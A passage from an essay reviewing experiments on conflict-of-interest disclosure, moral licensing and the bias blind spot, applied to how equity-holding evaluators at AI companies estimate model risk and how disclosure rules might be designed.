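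Advisers showed no measurable bias toward jar A when the 50-cent bonus was hidden, but when recipients knew about it, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher as jar A than as jar B. This difference is small for jars worth nearly $18 on average, and it is only marginally significant in the most cautious version of the analysis. Still, it is striking that the bias appeared only when the bonus was disclosed.

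The threat of punishment has had a more encouraging effect. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The investor predicted a number between 1 and 100 and decided how much money to stake on the prediction. Only the adviser knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so the honest suggestion was the midpoint, 38. The adviser's bonus rose with the investor's prediction, but there was no bonus if the investor staked nothing. In some sessions, the investor could commit to spending 10 points to fine the adviser 25 points if the advice was more than 10 away from the true number.

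When the conflict was hidden, advice missed the honest midpoint by an average of 20, whether or not fines were available. Disclosure alone reduced this to 15, a difference that could be due to chance, and disclosure combined with fines reduced it to 10. Only 15 percent of investors in the combined condition chose to fine, so the threat of a fine mattered more than its use. Disclosure alone did not make advice worse, possibly because suspicious investors could keep their money. When fines were unavailable, 22 percent of investors who knew about the conflict staked nothing, compared with none of those who did not know.

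An AI company or a regulator could in principle penalize evaluators whose estimates prove badly wrong. This could work for a claim that a model cannot carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, because an outside tester might disprove it. It would work poorly for the probability of a catastrophe. If an evaluator puts that probability at 2 percent and no catastrophe occurs, nobody learns whether 10 percent would have been a better estimate. Church and Kuang acknowledged that the threat of penalties would be weaker where bad luck could explain bad advice. When disasters are rare, bad advice can also go unnoticed because no disaster happens to follow it.

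Professional norms may matter as much as penalties. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that having to disclose a conflict makes advisers think about how someone in their role should behave, which reinforces whatever norm they already associate with it, whether that is to put clients first or to look after themselves. In Sah's experiments, volunteers playing medical advisers tended to give less biased advice when they had to disclose, while volunteers playing financial advisers gave more biased advice. Real professionals in both fields typically became less biased.

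It is unclear which norm disclosure would reinforce in an AI company. An evaluator who sees the job as protecting the public might become more careful after publishing a shareholding, but one who sees it as helping the company ship its next model responsibly might not, and could even treat the disclosure as one more completed requirement. *Calories and conflict* (2021), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of Sah's findings, says that organizations where self-interest is the norm may have to change that norm before introducing disclosure.

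### Do the favorable results depend on obvious lies?

Cain returned to the debate with a critique of the favorable experiments. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. (Cain had an obvious stake in this argument, as a co-author of the original experiments.)

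Cain and Banker pointed out that Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value. Many advisers went outside it, and feedback in the next round often exposed the lie, which made a disclosed conflict look damning. Church and Kuang's advisers also knew that anything outside their range was wrong, and the experimental system automatically punished bad advice if the investor had chosen the fine. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that the option they were paid to recommend was clearly worse, while the financial advisers could plausibly defend theirs. When Sah removed this difference, Cain and Banker wrote, the results showed only that disclosure reduces intentional lying when medical norms apply. Those results don't cover sincere bias, which Cain considers more common than deliberate corruption.

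Church and Kuang's numbers fit the critique well. If advisers erred upward, as their pay encouraged, an average miss of 20 means they suggested about 58, which they knew was impossible. With disclosure and fines, the average suggestion would have been about 48, which is still too high but within the range. The advisers may have given up lies that could get them fined but kept exaggerating where they could defend it. Deck and Tracy's results also fit. Disclosure made their advisers more biased even though ratings mattered, and nobody can prove that an adviser lied about how much a photographed jar of coins seemed to be worth.

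The critique is a less convincing defense of the original experiments, because they did not test sincere bias either. In the coin-jar study, advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested values that were on average $7.10 higher than they privately believed, so on average they were exaggerating knowingly, even if they could deny it.

Disclosure can fail even when advisers know the truth for certain. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them that exactly 409 were filled in. Recipients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within 10. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. Any inflated number was therefore a lie, yet advice was too high by an average of 92 dots when the conflict was disclosed, compared with 29 when it was hidden. Disclosure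 also doubled the proportion of advisers who gave clearly biased advice, from 33 to 67 percent.

The effect of disclosure seems to depend on whether anyone can catch the adviser, rather than on whether the adviser is lying. This makes disclosure less promising at AI companies, where risk estimates usually depend on judgment calls that outsiders cannot check. If evaluators published their test procedures and raw results along with their shareholdings, other experts could see where a conclusion went beyond the evidence, and disclosure might work more as it did in Koch and Schmidt's study.

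These experiments give little reason to think disclosure would improve the judgment of an evaluator whose optimism is sincere. Advisers' private estimates were almost the same with and without disclosure in both the coin-jar and house-price studies.

### Declining the conflict

In all the experiments described so far, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein then ran two more in which advisers could decline it, and these gave the strongest results in favor of disclosure.

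In the first experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if the recipient's guess was accurate and earning $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The second option created a conflict of interest, and 63 percent of advisers took it when recipients would not learn of their choice, compared with 33 percent when recipients would. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high instead of 62, and the proportion of recipients who guessed correctly was 35 percent instead of 14. Most of the advisers who declined the conflict gave ethical reasons, although declining could also pay, since recipients put more trust in advisers who announced that they had no conflict.

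The second experiment repeated this with 248 university alumni as advisers and added a voluntary version, in which advisers decided whether to disclose and recipients learned if an adviser had refused to. Without disclosure, 39 percent of advisers chose the conflicted deal, compared with 16 percent under mandatory disclosure and 24 percent under voluntary disclosure. In the voluntary version, all 65 advisers who declined the conflict told their recipients so, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it disclosed it.

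In the second experiment, disclosure improved advice only because it led more advisers to remove their own stakes by declining the conflict of interest. It did not improve the advice of those who accepted the conflict, which was about 144 dots too high without disclosure and 146 dots too high with mandatory disclosure. Advisers who declined the conflict were almost perfectly accurate in every condition.

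Disclosure did not worsen the advice of advisers who chose to accept the conflict either, though it did worsen the advice of those who had no choice. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing requires advisers to feel that they have behaved honestly in a situation they could not avoid. Only 14 to 31 advisers accepted the conflict in each condition with or without mandatory disclosure. But if this explanation is right, disclosure is particularly likely to backfire at companies that pay everyone in shares, because an evaluator there can reasonably think that the conflict comes with the job. Offering a cash alternative would remove that excuse, even for evaluators who kept their equity.

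A company that wanted this benefit would therefore need to offer evaluators equally senior jobs without equity and publish who had taken them. It would also have to announce the disclosure rule before evaluators accept equity. Sah notes that advisers are more likely to avoid a conflict of interest if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose it. New hires could decline equity, but current evaluators already hold their shares.

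Employees of AI companies would also give up much more money by declining a conflict. Advisers in the first of these two experiments who declined it earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. An evaluator at a fast-growing AI company might give up millions of dollars by declining equity. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure becomes a stronger deterrent as the temptation grows, because a more tempting conflict does more damage to a person's reputation when others learn of it. That is plausible for a doctor who accepts a vacation from a drug company while colleagues refuse, but less so in a company where nearly every colleague would be disclosing a large holding of the same shares.

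## Experiments on how disclosure changes the people who hear it

Recipients in the coin-jar and house-price studies discounted inflated advice too little. The advice would have done little harm if they had discounted it by the right amount. Later experiments found odder reactions. For example, some people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but followed the advice more often.

### Following advice that one trusts less

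Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 people at a truck parked in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, who had to choose between rolling die A and die B. The number rolled determined a small prize. Die A had much better prizes, and 98 percent of people in a pilot test preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest got their own roll only if the stranger chose die B. Some of these advisers had to write this on the advice form, and the rest had to keep it secret. The strangers could see every prize and chose while the adviser watched.

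Most of the conflicted advisers recommended die B. When the conflict was hidden, 53 percent of the people who got this bad advice followed it, compared with 81 percent when the conflict was disclosed. Yet the people who read the disclosure were less likely to think the adviser had put their interests first, and they were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down.

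The researchers called this the burden of disclosure, meaning the pressure people feel to follow advice they trust less. It seems to have two causes. Rejecting advice right after a disclosure can look like an accusation of bias, which most people would rather not make to someone's face. A disclosure can also sound like a request for a favor, because both people now know that the adviser loses money if the other person declines. Sah and her colleagues compared this to the pressure people feel when they meet a panhandler they would have crossed the street to avoid.

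*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) tested the effect on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut. A well-dressed man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey, then let them swap the $5 for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10 but averaged less than $5. Eight percent took the lottery when he made no recommendation, 20 percent when he recommended it, and 42 percent when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, although this disclosure made them trust him less. Passengers told the researchers that they hadn't wanted to imply he was biased or to cost him his bonus.

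A ferry passenger who gives in loses only a dollar or two, but the effect persisted when Sah and colleagues raised the top prize in the die-roll game to a $50 voucher, which is still a small sum. The table gives the percentage of people who followed bad advice in four of their experiments.

| Situation | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
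| Only the adviser knew one of the prizes | 64% | 87% |
| Chose after the adviser had left | 15% | 59% |
| Chose in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same people, after a chance to change their minds alone | 28% | 50% |

Having a third party disclose the conflict also helped. When choosers learned about it from their printed instructions, 52 percent followed the bad advice, compared with 84 percent when the adviser told them. They trusted the advice about equally in both cases, so the difference came from social pressure and not from what they knew. A further experiment separated two parts of that pressure. The advice was followed by 47 percent of choosers who read that the adviser didn't know about the warning, 72 percent of those who read that the adviser did know, and 92 percent of those whose adviser disclosed the conflict directly.

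These measures reduced the harm from disclosure, but disclosure still didn't protect people. Third-party disclosure only brought compliance down to about where it had been in the first experiment with no disclosure. People who chose alone were still far more likely to take the bad advice if they knew about the conflict. Their advisers would learn what they chose days later, by receiving or not receiving a $5 voucher, so they may still have wanted to avoid costing the adviser money after the meeting.

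An official who reads an AI company's risk report should feel little of this pressure. The official never has to face the author, and few people would approve a dangerous model to spare a researcher a loss on $43.9 million in shares. Directors, however, hear risk estimates in person from executives they know, and at Anthropic two of those executives sit on the board. A director who responds to a disclosed stake by asking for another estimate comes close to calling a colleague biased. The experiments suggest that directors should learn about holdings from someone other than the executive presenting the estimate, and should decide after that executive has left the room.

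The same goes for meetings with outsiders. Karnofsky was conscientious in mentioning his wife's position at the start of meetings, but personal disclosure creates the most pressure. A note from someone else before the meeting would give the same information with less awkwardness.

### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

People sometimes trust an adviser more after a disclosure. Sah and two colleagues analyzed more than 250 recorded consultations at four veterans' hospitals. The patients had just learned that they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar five-year results. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased toward surgery. Six months later, 71 percent of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26 percent of the others. The two groups had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery beforehand.

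That gap probably exaggerates the effect, since surgeons who admit to a bias may also differ in how they talk about the options. The researchers therefore showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing the surgeon and randomly chose who would hear the admission. Of those who heard it, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 65 percent of those who didn't. The men who heard it trusted the surgeon's expertise more, which statistically accounted for their choices. Part of this smaller gap may also come from the script, in which the surgeon reminded patients that he knew more about surgery than radiation. An evaluator who disclosed only a shareholding would not make that kind of claim.

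Sah found a similar effect with a purely financial conflict. She and her colleagues showed young adults a blog post that praised an apartment-rental website. Disclosing in a large, bold sentence that the website had paid for the post made readers more inclined to take the blogger's advice and to see her as an expert. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterward. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as it was with no disclosure. Sah argues that people who barely notice a disclosure take it as a mark of professional standing, and that only those who stop to think about it treat it as a warning.

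Equity in an AI company could easily impress people in this way. A very large holding usually means that someone joined early, and readers may infer, perhaps correctly, that this person knows the models unusually well. Readers will probably only glance at a line about shares deep inside a long technical report, as the blog readers did. Sah recommends giving people the disclosure before the advice and making it prominent. For a risk report, this would mean listing the authors' holdings on a separate page before the results.

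### Readers who know about a conflict and do nothing

Two large trials outside the laboratory found almost no reaction to disclosure. The first, *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), involved about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic whose doctors had received at least $20,000 from industry. The hospital, not the doctor, sent some patients a letter about the payments before their appointment, a design based partly on the die-roll experiments. A control group received the usual appointment letter.

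When surveyed afterward, 57 percent of patients knew about their doctor's financial ties. But the letter had no significant effect on their trust in the doctor or the hospital, or on how many of them missed or canceled appointments. Only 6 percent of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor. According to *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, patients also became more confident that they could judge how such conflicts might affect their care. That is worrying if their judgment of the doctor did not change.

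Sah thinks the patients persuaded themselves to keep trusting their doctors because looking for a new one while ill is hard. Officials who depend on an AI company for most of what they know about its models may feel a similar temptation to trust the company.

The second trial is closer to a regulator's situation, because its subjects were expert reviewers who read alone and were under no pressure to please the author. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019) reports the trial, in which 838 reviewers judged 1,480 real manuscripts for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* over nearly four years. Only some of the reviewers saw the authors' full conflict-of-interest statements.

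John and colleagues found that reviewers who saw the statements gave manuscripts an average quality score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.70 from reviewers who didn't. For manuscripts whose authors had a conflict to declare, the averages were 2.96 from reviewers who saw the statements and 2.85 from those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reviewers had said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. But when asked to score the same manuscript again as if they had been in the other group, they gave nearly identical scores.

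The reviewers may have been right not to adjust their scores. The trial had no independent measure of the manuscripts' quality, so nobody can say whether the conflicted ones deserved lower scores. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) offers another explanation, that reviewers had no clear guidance on what to do with the information. Løberg, interviewed in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020), was not surprised by the result. He said people tend to judge quality by whether researchers did the work correctly, and suggested that a conflict might instead affect a paper's credibility. An official could likewise approve of every test in a risk report and still doubt its conclusion, but the trial didn't ask reviewers about that kind of doubt.

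Readers do react when a disclosure is damning enough. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility of biomedical research*, 50 hospital clinicians read about a fictional antidepressant study. They found it much less credible if they also learned that its presenter had financial ties to the industry and that a ghostwriter had been involved. The experiment can't separate the effect of the financial ties from that of the ghostwriting, which most clinicians would consider a breach of professional ethics. Disclosing that employees own shares in their company would probably provoke a milder reaction, because owning them is not scandalous.

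Some evidence suggests that people react more strongly to equity than to other payments. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) describes an experiment in which people considered joining a hypothetical medical trial. They were less willing to join if the researchers disclosed an equity stake than if the researchers disclosed a per-patient payment or nothing. The reason was unclear, and because the choice had no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the people who were put off made a better decision.

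### Discounting good advice

Some evaluators who own shares will judge the risk correctly, and disclosure may lead people to reject their advice too. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments on this problem, with 1,766 people. In the first, participants chose between two investment portfolios, which were die rolls worth an average of $17 and $13. The adviser always recommended the better one. Some participants also learned that the adviser would receive a $10 bonus if they followed the recommendation.

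Of the participants who heard the disclosure, 33 percent wanted a different adviser next time, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. Among participants who could see every possible prize, and so could check the advice themselves, 13 percent chose the worse portfolio after a disclosure and 4 percent did without one. Sah and Feiler concluded that people treat a conflict of interest as evidence of bad character, whatever the quality of the advice.

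This penalty depends on whether the adviser seems responsible for the conflict. In another experiment, the adviser again recommended the better portfolio but would have earned the bonus only if the client chose the worse one. Some clients learned about the bonus and also that the adviser had no say in it. Of these clients, 7 percent wanted a new adviser, compared with 18 percent of those who learned only about the bonus and 14 percent of those who received no disclosure. Clients who learned that the adviser had no say also rated the adviser as more trustworthy than the other two groups did.

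Both findings matter for AI companies. Nearly everyone who works at one holds equity, so readers are likely to see it as part of the job rather than a sign of greed, and honest evaluators may lose little by disclosing it. An evaluator who recommends delaying a release is like the adviser who gave up the bonus. This is experimental support for Greenblatt's argument that a warning carries more weight from someone who loses money by giving it, at least if the audience knows about the loss.

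But an explanation that protects honest evaluators could also protect biased ones. If a company reports that all staff receive shares as standard pay, readers may be less wary of a falsely reassuring estimate as well as a sound one. Sah and Feiler tested the explanation only with advisers who gave good advice.

### How much to discount, and whom to believe instead

Robertson repeated the coin-jar task online with 743 people, who saw photographs of the jars and received the average advice from the original experiment. He measured how far their estimates were from the private estimates of advisers without a conflict of interest. This avoids the problem that nearly everyone had undervalued the jars.

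| Advice | What people learned about the adviser's pay | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | $9.76 |
| Accurate | Rewarded accuracy | $3.56 |
| Accurate | Nothing | $4.71 |
| Accurate | Rewarded high estimates | $4.77 |
| Inflated | Nothing | $4.85 |
| More inflated | Rewarded high estimates | $6.49 |
| More inflated | Rewarded high estimates, with the average size of the bias | $6.95 |
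| One inflated, one accurate | Nothing | $3.97 |
| One more inflated, one accurate | How each adviser was paid | $2.74 |

("More inflated" is the advice that advisers in the original experiment gave when they had to disclose.)

People who got accurate advice did about equally well whether they heard nothing about the adviser's pay or heard that it rewarded high estimates. They seem to have been wary already. They did better when they learned that the adviser's pay rewarded accuracy. Similarly, officials who already assume that evaluators own shares would learn little from a list of holdings, but more from being told that an evaluator owns none. This favors removing equity, provided that the resulting estimate is better and the company tells readers about the change.

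Robertson also tested whether disclosure works better when it includes the size of the bias. He told one group that advisers paid this way gave advice averaging $7.68 too high. If everyone in that group had subtracted $7.68, their average error would have been about $2.54. It was $6.95, no better than for people who learned only that a conflict existed. A few participants did subtract. Others decided that a biased adviser was worthless and relied on their own guesses, which was a mistake, because people with no advice made the largest errors. The figure did help a minority, as the proportion who did at least as well as a typical person with an openly unconflicted adviser rose from 11 to 21 percent.

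Readers of an AI risk report have a harder task, because nobody can tell them how much to adjust for bias. An official who disregards the whole report could, like the people who ignored their adviser, end up relying on a guess about a system that the company's staff know far better.

A second opinion worked much better than a more detailed disclosure. Disclosure had made errors larger when people had a single, conflicted adviser. When they also had an adviser with no conflict, disclosure reduced the average error from $3.97 to $2.74, because they could see which adviser to believe. Robertson warns against leaving people to seek a second opinion themselves, since they were poor judges of when they needed one. Participants with no adviser were the most confident in their estimates, while those with two advisers and full disclosure were the least confident but the most accurate.

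This is a serious limitation for disclosure at companies where every evaluator owns shares. Readers can compare the estimates of evaluators with large and small stakes, but they can't consult one who has no stake. Disclosure would be more useful if the report also included an estimate from an outside tester with no shares or from an evaluator the company paid in cash. That person would need proper access to the model. Robertson's second adviser had examined the jars as closely as the first, but an outsider who gets a few days with a finished model is more like the original recipients, who only glimpsed the jars.

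## Experiments on whether people can see and correct their own bias

Disclosure would depend less on its readers if it also made evaluators correct themselves. An evaluator who has to write "I hold $10 million in this company" above a risk estimate might wonder whether the money had biased the estimate, and reexamine the evidence. The coin-jar and house-price studies gave little sign of such a correction. To correct a bias, a person has to suspect it exists and roughly know its direction and size. The direction is obvious with equity, but research on how people judge their own objectivity suggests that few suspect themselves of bias.

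### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, first demonstrated it by describing eight common biases to Stanford students and asking them to rate how strongly they and other people showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). The biases included taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and letting self-interest shape one's view of the greater good. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the survey with students in Hong Kong and two larger American samples.

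| People asked | Own bias | Other people's bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 Stanford students, about the average American | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| 30 Stanford students, about their classmates | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| 45 Hong Kong students, about fellow students | 5.60 | 6.35 |
| 303 Americans, about others | 4.64 | 5.78 |
| 621 Americans, about others | 4.69 | 6.48 |

The gap appeared every time. According to APS Observer's *Why the Bias Blind Spot Matters and How to Reduce It*, researchers around the world have found it for more than 50 biases.

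People may only be guessing when they rate the average American, so Pronin and her colleagues also asked people about a bias they had just shown. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the high score had a higher opinion of the test. These students then read a description of this tendency and saw both partners' scores and opinions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the score's influence at 4.30 on average for their partner's opinion and 3.57 for their own.

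In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves as better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and said how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 conceded that it would rate them less favorably. Most of the rest stood by their ratings, and some thought they had been too modest. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that even smaller shares conceded any bias, 18 percent of 621 Americans and 21 percent of 43 Hong Kong students, who were already familiar with research on biased judgment.

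A disclosure rule that reminds evaluators about conflicts of interest would work much like these descriptions. Evaluators could easily agree with the reminder but think it applies to their colleagues rather than to themselves.

### Why people look for bias and find none

Emily Pronin's explanation, in her 2009 chapter *The Introspection Illusion*, is that people check themselves for bias by searching their own thoughts. Most biases leave no trace there, so people who search honestly find nothing and take this as proof that they are objective. People can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by their actions.

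Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether people recognize their own bias in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). They gave people a test, told them all that they had done badly, and asked them to think aloud about whether the test was any good. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased. Observers reasonably judged the harshest critics of the test to be the most biased, but the test-takers' ratings of their own bias were not significantly related to how harsh they had been. Some observers also heard the test-takers' spoken thoughts, but this did not change how biased they thought the test-takers were.

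People do notice their own bias when it comes with a feeling. Pronin describes an experiment in which students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20 percent from the admission scores of applicants from the Northeast. Students from the Northeast found the plan irritating and took their irritation as a sign of bias. But if the experimenter mentioned that the questionnaire's purple paper had been annoying people, they blamed the paper for their irritation and rated themselves as less biased.

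A tester who holds equity may read an ambiguous result favorably without thinking about money or feeling greedy. If someone later asks whether the shares influenced that reading, the tester can search their memory in good faith and say no.

The introspection account probably explains only part of the blind spot. If it explained all of it, the gap between how people rate themselves and others should disappear for failings they can't help noticing, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a gap for these failings too, about a third as large as the gap for biases, so some of the blind spot may be ordinary self-flattery. The survey of 30 Stanford students seemed to show no gap for these failings, but it was too small to rule one out.

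*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) compared the introspection account with two rivals in two experiments with 1,057 people. One rival was that people who think they are less biased than others are right. The researchers tested this by measuring six biases directly, and for five of them the size of a person's blind spot did not predict how biased the person was. The introspection account did only a little better. People said they relied more on how people generally behave than on what goes on in a person's mind, even when judging themselves, though this preference was weaker than when they judged others. The tendency to rely on introspection when judging oneself explained about 1 percent of the variation in blind spots.

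The other rival explanation was that the questions themselves create much of the gap. A questionnaire that begins by explaining that people show some bias gives readers a strong hint about how to rate the average person, but no information about themselves. Consistent with this, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings, and more of them fell above the middle of the scale (74 percent against 50 percent in the first experiment). Mandel and colleagues concluded that this explanation had the most support. They also pointed out that, on nearly every item, the Stanford students in the first survey had rated their parents as no more biased than themselves.

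This is a reasonable warning against taking the size of the gap literally, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. If people sincerely believed that others were more biased, more of their ratings of others would also fall above the middle of the scale. Self-ratings might vary more because people know more about themselves. The explanation also fits poorly with the results from the paired students, who saw more bias in a specific partner whose score and opinion were in front of them.

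### Intelligence, advice and training

AI companies hire very able people, who might be better than others at noticing their own biases. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure how much individuals differ in this. It describes 14 biases and asks people to rate themselves and the average American on each, from 1 to 7. A person's score is the average difference between the two ratings. Of 661 people who took it, 85 percent rated themselves as less biased than the average American by more than chance would easily explain, and only one person showed a clear difference the other way. The average score was about 1.5 points. Scores were fairly stable when people retook the test eight days later.

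The size of people's blind spots had little to do with their intelligence. It was unrelated to their verbal scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and people with higher math scores had only very slightly smaller blind spots. People who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer had somewhat smaller blind spots, but scores on a broad test of decision-making skill were unrelated to blind spot size.

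By contrast, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* that people who scored higher on several measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots, though they were generally no less prone to the biases themselves. They asked about errors of reasoning, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, while Scopelliti and colleagues asked mostly about social biases. That difference may not explain the disagreement, because Mandel and colleagues used both kinds and again found slightly larger blind spots in abler people. All of these correlations are small, so clever evaluators are unlikely to be much better than other people at seeing their own bias, and they may be a little worse.

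A large blind spot could also make an evaluator less willing to listen to others. In another experiment by Scopelliti and colleagues, 178 people estimated the weights of 30 household objects from photographs, saw another participant's guess, and could then revise their own. Those with relatively small blind spots moved an average of 22 percent of the way toward the other guess, compared with 16 percent for those with large ones. The difference is modest, and nobody had a financial stake. But both groups gave the other person's guess very little weight, which is discouraging for a company that hopes a second opinion will correct its evaluators. Such a company would do better to send both estimates to whoever makes the decision.

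The same researchers tested whether people with large blind spots learn less from training. They randomly assigned some of 297 people to read a short article about the tendency to explain behavior by personality when the situation is the real cause. The article gave examples and told readers to think about the situation. All participants then answered nine questions designed to provoke the error. The training reduced errors by about 30 percent overall, but the reduction was statistically clear only for people whose blind-spot score was below 2.55.

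People with large blind spots may have gained less from the training because they had fewer errors to correct. In Scopelliti and colleagues' regression, each extra point on the blind-spot score went with about 14 percent fewer errors among people who had no training. Those who had the training made about the same number of errors whatever their score. Scopelliti and colleagues instead took the smaller gain to mean that people who think they are unbiased resist correction.

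### Admitting bias without reducing it

Pronin and Kugler eliminated the blind spot, at least briefly, by having some students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about how unconscious influences shape behavior and how poorly people detect them. In what they thought was a separate study, students then rated how susceptible they and their classmates were to various biases. Those who had read an unrelated article rated themselves less susceptible than their classmates, as people usually do, but those who had read about unconscious influences showed no such gap. Pronin suggests that warnings often fail because people learn what a bias is without learning that they wouldn't feel it.

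The experiment measured how students saw themselves and did not check whether their judgments became more accurate. A person can rate themselves as more biased simply because an authoritative article said that everyone is biased. The article also drew on studies of unconscious influence, and later researchers have failed to reproduce some famous results in that field. Scopelliti and colleagues mention a training program that reduced the blind spot by as much as 39 percent, but people can become more aware of their bias without becoming less biased.

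People can admit to a bias and still trust the judgment it affects. Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?* reported on experiments by Pronin, Katherine Hansen and colleagues in which people used an evaluation method they conceded was biased, yet insisted their judgments were objective. An evaluator could likewise sincerely declare a conflict of interest without changing their risk estimate.

Even a tester who accepted that their estimate was probably biased would not know how much to change it. If they had put the risk at 6 percent, knowing that shares tend to make people optimistic would give them a reason to raise it, but no reason to choose 10 percent, the figure an impartial tester would give, over 7 or 20.

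### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran experiments that measured the bias. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000. Both students read the same case materials, and each privately predicted how much a judge would award. They then tried to negotiate a settlement. Part of their pay depended on the settlement, and delays cost them both money.

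Students earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the judge's actual award, so they had good reason to be honest. In an early version, those playing the motorcyclist still predicted awards about $14,500 higher on average than those playing the driver. This makes the experiments more relevant to sincere bias than the coin-jar study, where advisers mostly exaggerated knowingly. (The gap was smaller if students learned which side they were on only after reading the materials.)

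In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to remove the bias. Some students read a description of self-serving bias and its effect on negotiations, then took a short test to show that they had understood it, but the two sides' predictions remained as far apart as before. The students did become more inclined to expect bias from their opponents, as research on the blind spot would predict. Having students write an essay supporting the other side did not help either, and may have made things slightly worse.

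One exercise did reduce the bias. After reading the case, students learned about the bias and that it could come from failing to think about the weaknesses of their own side. They then had to list those weaknesses. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $22,000 to less than $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from about a third to about one in 25.

The successful exercise may have worked because it gave students something specific to do. They could notice that a witness's account hurt their side without detecting a bias in themselves, or even believing they had one. The article that reduced errors in the training study also showed people where to look, while the students who only read about self-serving bias had to work out what to do about it.

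These were small experiments with students who had played their roles for about an hour, and an evaluator may find it harder to set aside a career and fortune. The researchers measured how closely the two sides agreed, and two people can agree on a wrong answer. Still, the experiments are the best evidence here that people can reduce a sincere bias while the stake that causes it remains.

An AI company could easily adapt the exercise. Before settling on an estimate, evaluators who think a model is safe would write down the strongest reasons it might not be, including any dangerous ability their tests could have missed. The company could also publish the list so that readers could judge how serious the gaps were. Evaluators might list only trivial weaknesses and feel they had done their duty, much as disclosure may give people moral license. Having a colleague from another team add to the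 list would make that harder.

Pronin describes an experiment by Ehrlinger and colleagues (2005) in which some students predicted how likely various good and bad events were in their own future, while others only imagined answering such questions. Those who had made predictions were less willing to admit that their answers might be biased. Before they have seen any results, evaluators may therefore be more open to discussing how their shares could influence them.

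Other methods can reduce bias without requiring people to recognize it in themselves. Teachers grade papers without seeing the names, and orchestras have musicians audition behind a curtain. APS Observer recommends such blinding, and also recommends that people commit to their criteria in advance. A company can't blind evaluators to their own shares, but it could have them score a model's answers without knowing whether the model was their employer's or a rival's. It could also have them, before running the tests, write down which results would count as dangerous.

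### When a denial may be right

An Anthropic employee has said that equity hardly affects their decisions. Research on the bias blind spot doesn't disprove this, because any one person can be less biased than the typical person even though most people can't be. Pronin and colleagues calculated that up to 46 of the 79 Stanford students who rated themselves as better than average could have been correct.

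How confidently someone denies being biased also tells us little about how biased they are. Mandel and colleagues and West and colleagues both found almost no relationship between how biased people were and how they compared themselves with others. However, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found that people who were especially sure of their own objectivity were also especially likely to discriminate against women applying to be police chief. Even if the same were true of equity, a tendency across many people would be a poor basis for accusing any one evaluator of bias.

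People can also wrongly suspect themselves of bias. The students from the Northeast felt biased about the admissions plan, but they were no more likely to oppose it than students from elsewhere, nearly all of whom also opposed it. An AI company would therefore learn little by asking evaluators whether their shares affect their judgment. It would learn more by giving the same test results to people with and without shares and comparing their estimates.

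## Experiments in which the payment is removed or never depended on the answer

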